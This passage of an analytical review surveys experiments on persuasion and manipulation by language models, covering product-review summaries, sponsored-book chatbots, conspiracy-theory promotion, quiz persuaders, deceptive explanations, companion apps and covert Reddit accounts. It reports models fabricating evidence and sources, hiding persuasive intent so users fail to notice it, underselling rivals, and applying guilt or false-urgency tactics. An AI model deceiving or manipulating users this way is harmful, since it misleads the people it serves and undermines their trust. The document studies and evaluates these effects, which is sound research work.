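Models can also slant a text when nobody has asked them to persuade. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models summarize Amazon product reviews and media interviews. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled each source text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in an average of 26.42% of cases across the models.

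Most of these changes were mild. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), breaks them down for four models. For product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6–7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% by the fourth. Complete reversals from negative to positive happened in 1.4–2.2%. Two newer models added later, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, changed the label in about 27% of reviews and 44% of interviews, more often than most of the original four.

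A summary is not always misleading when its sentiment label differs from the original review's. In one example, a customer likes a tablet's apps and light weight but complains about its storage and returns it. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and the summary negative. Yet the summary mentions both the good points and the return, which is arguably what a shopper needs to know. A peer reviewer of the paper by Alessa and colleagues raised the same problem, noting that the method assigns a single label even to texts that mix praise and criticism.

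UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a test of how summaries affect shoppers. Seventy people read either original reviews or model-written summaries for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals.

This gap doesn't describe the effect of a typical summary, because the researchers chose examples in which the framing had changed drastically, for instance from negative to positive. Suppose 2% of summaries reverse a negative review, each reversal raises purchase intentions by 32 points, and the other summaries have no effect. The average increase would then be only about 0.6 points. The average effect could even be negative, because the models toned down praise more often than they reversed criticism, and toned-down praise presumably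 makes people less likely to buy.

The chosen cases still matter when a sender can choose which summary to publish. A shop could generate 50 summaries of each review and publish the one that sells best. For those cases, the study comes fairly close to showing a loss to buyers, because people who saw the full review were much less willing to buy. But nobody bought anything, so the study can't show whether the products would have disappointed buyers. A summary that turns a complaint into praise may also contain errors, and then it doesn't mislead with true statements alone.

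### Slanted summaries in search results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested deliberately slanted summaries. They showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on four publicly debated health topics. A control group saw no AI summary. The others saw a summary that stressed either benefits or harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page.

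A summary about benefits made attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favorable, and one about harms made them 0.27 less favorable. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Summaries about harms also reduced people's intention to act by 0.21 standard deviations and their support for related policies by 0.23. Summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. They changed attitudes more among people who knew less about the topic and among those who trusted AI more.

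People who read opposite summaries ended up about half a standard deviation apart on the same questions. The two groups can't both hold the attitude that the full evidence would have led them to, so one probably ended up further from it than the other. The control group isn't a neutral benchmark either, because someone who had never heard of a treatment's side effects might decide better after a one-sided summary of its harms than with no summary. The experiment therefore shows that the summaries shifted attitudes, but not which readers were worse off as a result.

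Varying a summary's position is a cleaner test of bias than varying its slant, because the text stays the same. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes further than those in the middle, by 0.17 standard deviations for harms and 0.10 for benefits, though the second difference could be due to chance. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. A Bayesian who read the whole page and knew that the researchers had chosen the position at random would end up with the same belief either way. But some participants may have stopped reading before the middle, or assumed that a search engine puts the most reliable material first.

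### A chatbot that sells books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick one book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants believed they would receive the book they picked. The system designated a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality or whether it suited the reader.

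One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b). In one version, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In another, it had instructions to persuade people to choose them. A third version added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and a fourth added an instruction to hide the persuasion.

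| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 pp |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 pp |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 pp |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 pp |
| Persuasion with instruction to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 pp |

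People who chose at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. People using the search page did not clearly exceed that rate, and replacing the page with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first made no clear difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

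### How the models steered

The models praised sponsored books and talked down the others. They used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books, and linked them to the user's tastes 65 points more often. They used caveats or lukewarm language for the other books 55 points more often, and gave them flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

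Some of what the chatbots said was untrue. Embellishment was 43 points more common for sponsored books and outright fabrication was 3 points more common, so the experiment can't show how persuasive a strictly truthful chatbot would have been. But the techniques most closely linked to choosing a sponsored book were the caveats and flat descriptions, followed by personalization. A chatbot can use caveats and flat descriptions to undersell a rival book without saying anything false. Salvi and colleagues caution that this link may not be causal, because the models chose their techniques in response to each conversation, and users who invited more hedging may also have been easier to persuade.

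The version with hidden persuasion supports the same explanation. Models told to hide their persuasion described the books more evenly: sponsored books got only 29 extra words, and flat descriptions were only 8 points more common for the other books. Their success rate was 20.5 points lower than with open persuasion, but the gap shrank to 1.7 points when Salvi and colleagues adjusted for the differences in technique and language. Hiding the persuasion reduced the sender's sales of sponsored books by about a third, but his success rate was still 14 points higher than with the neutral chatbot.

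### What buyers noticed

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when the chatbot had been told to hide its intent. Of the products that people who reported bias named as promoted, 80% were sponsored in the first group and 68% in the second. The accuracy figures in the table include everyone, with a score of zero for anyone who reported no bias.

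Labels and a warning roughly doubled detection accuracy, to 35.1%, but reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points. With about 400 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points. The researchers tested the labels in February 2026, a few weeks after the version without them, so the two groups were recruited separately.

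Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. This would be a strategic error of the kind that Geng and Guan measured. But some participants may have understood the label and not minded, since a sponsored book can still be good.

### Did the buyers lose anything?

A success rate of 61.2% does not show that the models beat the Bayesian benchmark. Each catalog search gave the chatbot the five books that best matched the request, one of which was sponsored. If a reader likes all five about equally, she loses almost nothing by following the chatbot's advice. A Bayesian who was exactly indifferent could take the sponsored book every time, and the benchmark would then be 100%.

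To see how much people valued their choices, the researchers offered participants a dollar in place of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version, and none of the differences between versions was statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created genuine conviction rather than mere compliance. But successful manipulation would also produce conviction, because a reader who believes an inflated description will want to keep the book until she finds out what it is like.

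The second offer is more informative because it came after the researchers revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, equal to roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. Some of this decline may reflect annoyance at the deception rather than a lower opinion of the book. The share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had described every book neutrally, so persuasion may account for only about 2 points.

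The dollar test is also too coarse to rule out a loss. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred the dollar, so most of them had little to lose. The test detects a loss only when a book's value to the participant drops from above a dollar to below it. If the chatbot talked someone out of a book worth $6 to her and into one worth $3, she would prefer either book to the dollar, and the experiment would record no harm.

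## Do false claims persuade as well as true ones?

A sender who is free to lie can send every message an honest sender can, plus false ones, so the freedom to lie can only help him unless the receiver sees through it. People would have some protection against a lying sender if arguments for true claims persuaded them much more than arguments for false ones. In experiments with language models, this truth advantage is often small or absent.

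### What happens to the 60% limit

A judge who is wrong about the signaling scheme can end up convicting every defendant. If the prosecutor writes all 100 forensic reports himself, all saying "guilty", and she thinks they come from the original investigation, each report raises her belief in guilt to 50%. Her beliefs then average 50% instead of her prior of 30%. Bayes plausibility fails because she expects a "guilty" report 60% of the time and gets one every time. When a receiver can't check a claim and treats the fact that someone made it as evidence, her prior no longer limits how often the sender succeeds, because he can send the most effective message she will believe, whether or not it is true.

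Exaggeration can also sway a receiver who doesn't correct for it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) applies Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model to a language model that sees a number between 0 and 1 and whose objective is to get the receiver to choose an action slightly above it. A receiver who knows about this bias discounts the message. When the bias is 0.1, a receiver who takes the message at face value chooses actions that average about 0.6, while the true numbers average 0.5.

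A truth advantage restores some of the limit. Suppose the judge sees through a share d of the false reports and acquits those defendants, but believes all the other reports:

conviction rate = 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − d)

She has to detect 4/7 of the false reports, or about 57%, to bring the rate back down to 60%. If she knows she detects fewer than that, she should convict nobody, because the probability of guilt is below 50% even when she detects nothing false in a "guilty" report.

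### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A language model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so a model that argued for a theory was usually defending a false claim.

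| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

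In the first two rows, true claims were no more persuasive than false ones on average. Standard GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of conversations, so its safeguards made almost no difference. The three newer models moved people further in both directions, and the direction with the larger effect varied by model.

Participants in the first experiment started at an average of 55. The arguments in favor moved them about as far as evidence that is 1.8 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. But the model could produce such arguments for whichever side it was assigned, so they deserved much less weight. A judge who starts at 30% and treats each conversation as independent evidence of this strength would reach 43% after one and 58% after two, so the prosecutor could get every defendant convicted with two conversations per case.

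A shift of about 13 points toward a randomly assigned side is clear evidence of an error under the test based on average movement. People may have erred mainly in how they judged the source. The consent form warned that information might be inaccurate, but it didn't say that a random draw picked the model's side. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in either direction.

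In the first experiment, participants rated the model that promoted the theory as no more biased than the one that argued against it. They also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and said it told them more they hadn't heard before. But large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it: 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

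Among the three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini 3 Pro made the most false claims and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and in a study of political persuasion by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

### Accuracy instructions, refusals and corrections

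In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It became almost two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. This was a separately recruited sample, about ten years younger on average than the previous one, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment.

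They attribute the drop largely to refusals, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments account for roughly four of the seven points lost and refusals for the other three. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the other conversations, its arguments raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of their earlier effect.

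An experiment on debunking helps explain why the instruction hurt only one side. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points when it supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade, about as much as in the standard treatment, where it did try. Cutting the model's replies to about half their length didn't detectably weaken the effect, and neither did telling participants that it would try to persuade them. The effect weakened only when the model had to argue without evidence or reasons. If persuasion depends mostly on facts, a ban on inventing them does more harm to the side that has fewer real ones.

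Telling a model to be accurate only partly solves the problem, because true statements can still support a false conclusion. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. A model can mislead people largely through its selection of facts, as in the slanted news articles that Allen and colleagues tested. However, the people in these conversations may differ from the rest, because the experiments did not assign them to hear more accurate claims.

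When instructed to promote the theory and allowed to invent evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, even though it had no instruction to be accurate. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince, and only 3.6% of its claims supporting the theory were false. A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, but a sender who wants to promote them can choose a different model.

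Correcting the false claims also reduced belief in the theory. After the model had argued for a theory, participants read that it might have used false information, then talked to a second model that had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the model argued for the theory. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below that level.

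After the correction, a Bayesian could reasonably believe the claim less than she did at the start, because a sender who has to invent evidence probably has little real evidence to offer. But the correction was also a conversation with a persuasive model, which may explain the result equally well. It came immediately after the lie and was made with full knowledge of what the first model had said. A person misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get such a correction.

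### What people were willing to post

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in its favor rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 points with Grok 4, though both increases could be due to chance, and did not clearly change with Gemini 3 Pro.

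One possible reason is that people need to be surer of a claim to defend it in public than to believe it in private. Someone whose belief rises from 55 to 75 may still not be sure enough to post, while someone whose belief falls to 35 has good reason to drop a planned post. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was just as large among people whose beliefs hadn't moved toward the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing claims that may be false because this can damage their reputation. The posts were hypothetical, so the experiment measured only what people said they would share.

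### Right and wrong answers in a paid quiz

Quiz questions have known answers, which makes it easier to measure how much bad advice lowers accuracy. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), 888 Americans answered ten two-option questions. Some worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who was randomly assigned to steer them to the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers read that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful." A follow-up with 559 other people tested DeepSeek v3. Both models are now about two years old, and current ones are much more capable.

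| Persuader | Followed when steered right | Followed when steered wrong | Accuracy when steered right, compared with working alone | Accuracy when steered wrong, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | +12.2 pp | −15.1 pp |
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% | +7.8 pp | −7.8 pp |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% | +8.3 pp | −17.5 pp |
| Paid humans, same question types as DeepSeek | 89.8% | 28.2% | – | – |

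Claude was more persuasive than the humans in both directions. DeepSeek was clearly more persuasive than they were only when it argued for the wrong answer. (Some of the questions asked for forecasts. For these, the first two columns count the answer that matched the recent trend as right.)

Much of the gap between 88.6% and 45.7% reflects what people already knew, rather than an advantage of true claims. People who worked alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time, and Claude's lies lowered accuracy from that baseline slightly more than its good advice raised it. That result depends on the questions, however. When Liu and colleagues left out the 12 questions that more than 90% of people got right alone, good advice raised accuracy by 15.3 points and lies lowered it by 10.9.

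Someone who could tell good arguments from bad ones would have gained overall from a persuader that argued for the right answer half the time. But averaged across correct and incorrect advice, people paired with Claude got about 69% of the full set of questions right, no better than people working alone. Their average confidence was nevertheless 78.9 out of 100, compared with 66.5 for people working alone. This is good evidence that they trusted the advice too much.

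Wrong answers could also cost quiz takers a bonus. Liu and colleagues paid everyone £5 and gave another £10 to the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a persuader. The 50 most persuasive of the 354 human persuaders also earned £10, an average of only £1.41 per persuader. The humans wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70, so more motivated humans might have done better. But Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI is also more persuasive than expert humans, at least on policy questions.

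### Declining trust and confident language

The models' advantage shrank as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but the share of people who followed it fell by about 1 point per question. DeepSeek started 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question. Nearly all of the decline came from questions where the model argued for the wrong answer. On those questions, the share fell by 1.6 points per question for Claude and 1.3 for DeepSeek. The share who followed the human persuaders did not decline.

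Quiz takers weren't told the correct answers until the end, so they had to judge the persuader by what they already knew. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People who know more may be harder to persuade, but that would probably have caused a drop with human persuaders too, and there was none. People seem to have been learning how reliable the persuader was, as a Bayesian who didn't know the signaling scheme would.

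Liu and colleagues also looked for features of language that might explain Claude's advantage. The evidence was strongest for words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "totally". Claude used these more than the humans did, and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. In a model with five language features, such words accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead. Hedges such as "maybe" made no measurable difference.

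A Bayesian would ignore such words if she knew the sender used them equally often for true and false claims. But nobody assigned persuaders to sound more or less certain, so something else about Claude's messages may have persuaded people. DeepSeek used such words more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall.

The models also invented supporting details. In one chat, Claude tried to convince a quiz taker that Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation. When the quiz taker asked which documents showed this, Claude cited a monastery registry that listed him as "Brother Luther". A human persuader with the same task offered no source. The rules banned web searches, so the quiz taker could not look up the registry.

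### Explanations for false headlines

An invented reason can make a false claim more persuasive. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT (2024) collected 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people for *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*. Each person rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change the rating. The feedback was honest about half the time. Some participants saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a much older model than those in the quiz.

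The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), covers only the 589 people who rated headlines. A false label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The label alone therefore accounted for most of the change in belief, which is consistent with people treating an assertion as evidence.

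Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This doesn't establish that lies are more convincing, because people whose ratings start out roughly right can move further away from the truth than toward it. Someone who rates a false headline at 2, for example, can move one point toward the truth but three points away. The analysis also treats a person's 20 ratings as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

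Some deceptive explanations didn't support their conclusion, even if a reader accepted every statement in them. Readers believed false headlines about 0.35 points less after these explanations than after logically valid ones. Readers therefore have some defense against bad reasoning, which they can check on the page, but much less against a false premise. People who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning weren't clearly better protected. People who said they knew more about a false headline's topic were somewhat more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

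### When the truth does win

True claims persuade better than false ones when something stops the sender from inventing evidence, as in the experiment with the accuracy instruction. They can also persuade better when the receiver knows enough to test them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a persuader who argued for the right or the wrong answer. The right answer had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. They found no such advantage for hints that named an answer without giving an argument. A person who has no firm view and is given no reasons has little basis for telling a true claim from a false one.

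A third condition is an opponent who can expose a lie. In the prosecutor's case, a defense lawyer who rebuts false reports raises d, the share of them that the judge recognizes as false. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with disputed factual claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims either with one AI adviser or after two had argued opposite sides, and debate improved their accuracy by 10% overall. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that debate helps people correct their judgments.

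Competition between senders doesn't guarantee this result, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory of rival explanations shows. But their senders only interpret facts that everyone already knows, whereas a debater can also introduce new facts and challenge false ones. In the COVID-19 study, people with mainstream beliefs improved by 15.2%, while those with skeptical beliefs, who initially misjudged the claims, improved by only 4.7%.

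## Do models use tactics aimed at known biases, and do those tactics work?

Besides making claims, a chatbot can pressure people, for example by appealing to guilt or inventing a deadline. Researchers can measure how often a model uses such tactics (propensity) by counting them in transcripts. They need a comparison group to measure how much people change as a result (efficacy).

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 1,000 times to chatbots that offer friendship or romance on five popular apps. In 37.4% of the replies, the chatbot used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking. The most common tactic, used in 34% of those replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In 16% of them, the chatbot hinted at something the user would miss out on.

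In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and got one of six fixed replies. Those who got an ordinary goodbye in return sent 0.23 more messages on average. The average was 0.98 after the most common tactic, a complaint that they were leaving already, and 3.60 after a rarer one, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The rarer tactic's effect was more than four times as large. Staying to hear one more thing isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because the line promises information.

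A model that people rate as convincing may not change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated model advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donations did not differ by whether they got advice from a model, a person or no one.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured how likely Google's Gemini 3 Pro was to manipulate people and how well it succeeded. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided money between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two fictitious health supplements.

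Two groups discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges. In one group, the model had a hidden goal and was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, it had the same goal but no prescribed tactics, and was instructed not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The comparison group read cards that also favored one side. The results therefore compare conversation with one-sided reading, and probably understate the model's effect relative to no message.

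Participants gave their view on a 0 to 100 scale before and after. Those who started opposed to the assigned side counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint. Those who started neutral or on the assigned side counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least halfway to that side's end of the scale. Participants could then give up part of a bonus to donate to a campaign group, invest in their chosen funds or try the supplement.

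| Task and outcome | Model told to use tactics | Model given only the goal | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened their view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: switched sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
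| Health: switched sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened their view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did and got more people to sign a petition, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In finance, both versions got more people to invest than the cards did. In health, the model with only a goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did.

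The weak health results may be due as much to the cards as to the model. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and changed more minds than the cards in the other tasks. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health.

People in India responded differently from people in the US and the UK on almost every outcome. This comparison pools people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so it does not show that the model was more or less persuasive in India.

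### Did more tactics go with larger effects?

A second language model checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging an out-group, casting doubt on other people or institutions, casting doubt on the user's perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Few of these correspond to a defined error in updating, so the results can't be expressed as an alpha or a beta.

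Gemini used at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations with simulated participants, where the rate was 22.3% with only a goal and 1.9% when Gemini was asked only to help the participant decide. Giving a model a goal seems to be enough to make it use some of these tactics.

The instruction more than tripled the use of tactics on policy, but the share of people who switched sides rose by only about 3 points. Given the sample sizes, the true effect could be anywhere from a drop of about 3 points to a rise of about 9. Across all three tasks, the instruction made a clear difference in 3 of 12 comparisons. Those 3 all measured beliefs and were in finance or health, where nobody coded the tactics. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses the tactics does not consistently predict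 how well they work, but they could compare the two directly only on policy.

A small difference between groups can also reflect a larger effect on the people who encounter a tactic. If each conversation has five replies and the tactics are spread evenly over them, about 37% of people would encounter at least one tactic when the model has only a goal, and 84% when it has the instruction. The instruction exposes only 47 more people in every 100, so a 3-point difference between the groups would mean an effect of about 7 points on those people.

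*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a smaller randomized trial, found a similar pattern. In it, 233 people discussed hypothetical financial or emotional problems with a model. In emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with a neutral assistant and 42.3% with one that had a hidden goal. When the assistant with the hidden goal was also given a list of psychological strategies, the rate was 41.5%. In financial problems, the rate with a hidden goal was about 60% with or without the strategies, compared with 28% or 36% for the neutral assistant (the paper gives both figures).

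Sabour and colleagues had only about 40 people in each group, so they could have missed a moderate effect of the strategies. In financial problems, the strategies also made participants more likely to notice an ulterior motive: 28.9% mentioned signs of one, compared with 13.2% without them. The weak results for psychological techniques fit the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that models persuade mainly by supplying information.

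### Covert accounts on Reddit

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed messages that models wrote to people who did not know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used models to post, through accounts that posed as human, on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

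The main ethical objection is that forum members never consented to take part. The accounts also broke the forum's rule against undisclosed automation, falsely claimed professions and traumas, and tailored replies to personal traits inferred from users' past posts. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level."

Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators released. The model labeled 43% as claiming a personal identity, 65% as appealing to personal experience and 75% as citing an outside source. It also checked them for eight kinds of biased reasoning.

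| Label | What the comment does | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Uses a vivid case as evidence that something is common | 43.8% |
| Representativeness | Judges likelihood by how well something fits a stereotype or story | 40.5% |
| Attribute substitution | Answers an easier question than the one at issue | 40.4% |
| Illusion of validity | Makes a prediction or causal claim with unwarranted certainty | 27.2% |
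| Confirmation bias | Dismisses evidence on the other side | 24.4% |
| Law of small numbers | Generalizes from a few cases | 20.4% |
| Affect | Replaces analysis with an emotional reaction | 19.8% |
| Base-rate neglect | Ignores a known base rate | 1.4% |

Base-rate neglect, the bias that helped the prosecutor most reliably, is almost absent here, but the models may still have used it. The label applied only if the base rate was available in context, and people arguing on a forum seldom state one. A comment that treats a vivid case as typical may well also lead readers to neglect the base rate.

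These labels describe the reasoning in a comment, not how it affected readers. A reader can notice that one plumber's story proves little. The frequencies also partly reflect how the Zurich researchers selected replies. Their system wrote 16 drafts of each reply and a model chose which one to post, so a tactic may be common because that model tended to choose drafts that used it.

The data provide almost no evidence of whether the tactics worked. People on this forum award a delta to a comment that changes their view, but the deltas are known only as totals per account. The release also doesn't identify which model or experimental condition produced each comment. So nobody can check whether comments with a given label changed more minds than comments without it.

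Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, had models answer old posts from the same forum. Nearly every answer expressed trust in the poster, but among successful human comments, those that had earned a delta, trust was the second rarest of nine features.

### Framing and status quo effects in a chat

In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) recruited 1,648 people to make decisions in a chat and randomly varied how the chatbot described the options, in order to manipulate known biases. Three problems tested framing, and three tested status quo bias, a preference for whatever option one already has. In one of the status quo problems, some people read that they already worked at College A and could move to College B, while others were shown the two jobs as equal alternatives.

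Before the decision, half the participants answered simple yes-or-no questions. The other half had to compare musicians or similar items, each described in terms of the others, and remember the details. Pilli and Nallur report effects as Cohen's h, a standardized difference between two shares. The table converts these to percentage points by assuming that the two groups' shares are equally far above and below 50%, which gives the largest gap consistent with each effect.

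| Decision | What varied | Gap after a simple chat | Gap after a demanding chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure result or gamble | Framing of the outcomes | 10 pp | 36 pp |
| Restaurant | Distance in miles or minutes | 14 pp | 7 pp |
| Public transit or car | Mention of sustainability | 11 pp | 28 pp |
| Budget allocation | Current option | 38 pp | 39 pp |
| Investment | Current option | 4 pp | 2 pp |
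| College job | Current option | 23 pp | 28 pp |

The budget and job effects were statistically significant after both kinds of chat. The gamble and transit effects were significant only after the demanding kind. The restaurant and investment problems showed no clear effect.

Pilli and Nallur conclude that mental load strengthened two of the framing effects, but their statistics support this less firmly than they suggest. For the transit problem after a simple chat, they report a confidence interval that excludes zero and a p-value of 0.39, which cannot both be right. The p-values imply intervals about twice as wide as those reported, in which case the difference between simple and demanding chats could be due to chance in both problems.

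Some of the gaps may also reflect sensible choices. Mentioning sustainability gives people a reason to take public transit, whereas framing in the strict sense changes only the wording. Someone who imagines working at College A may reasonably consider the expense and effort of moving. The gamble is the clearest example of bias, because a Bayesian would choose the same plan under either description.

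The chatbot in this study delivered wording that the researchers had adapted from older experiments, and it made no attempt to persuade anyone. The results therefore show that some known biases carry over to conversations with a model, but not that a model would find and use them by itself.

### Explanations written to persuade

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how hard a model tried to persuade, without targeting a named bias. Its 320 participants judged whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All four groups saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

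People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. The persuasive style did no better than the neutral one, and the extreme style seemed to do slightly worse. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups.

Relying more on a model that is usually right should raise people's accuracy, unless they also follow it more often when it is wrong. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found signs that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. If a model is right 70% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow 3% more of its correct predictions and 7% more of its wrong ones, then over 100 decisions they gain 2.1 correct answers and lose 2.1, so their accuracy doesn't change.

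The explanations always supported the model's actual prediction, so the study doesn't cover a sender with a hidden goal. Participants also learned the correct answer after every decision, which gave them an unusually good chance to discover how reliable the model was.

### Why coded transcripts show only correlations

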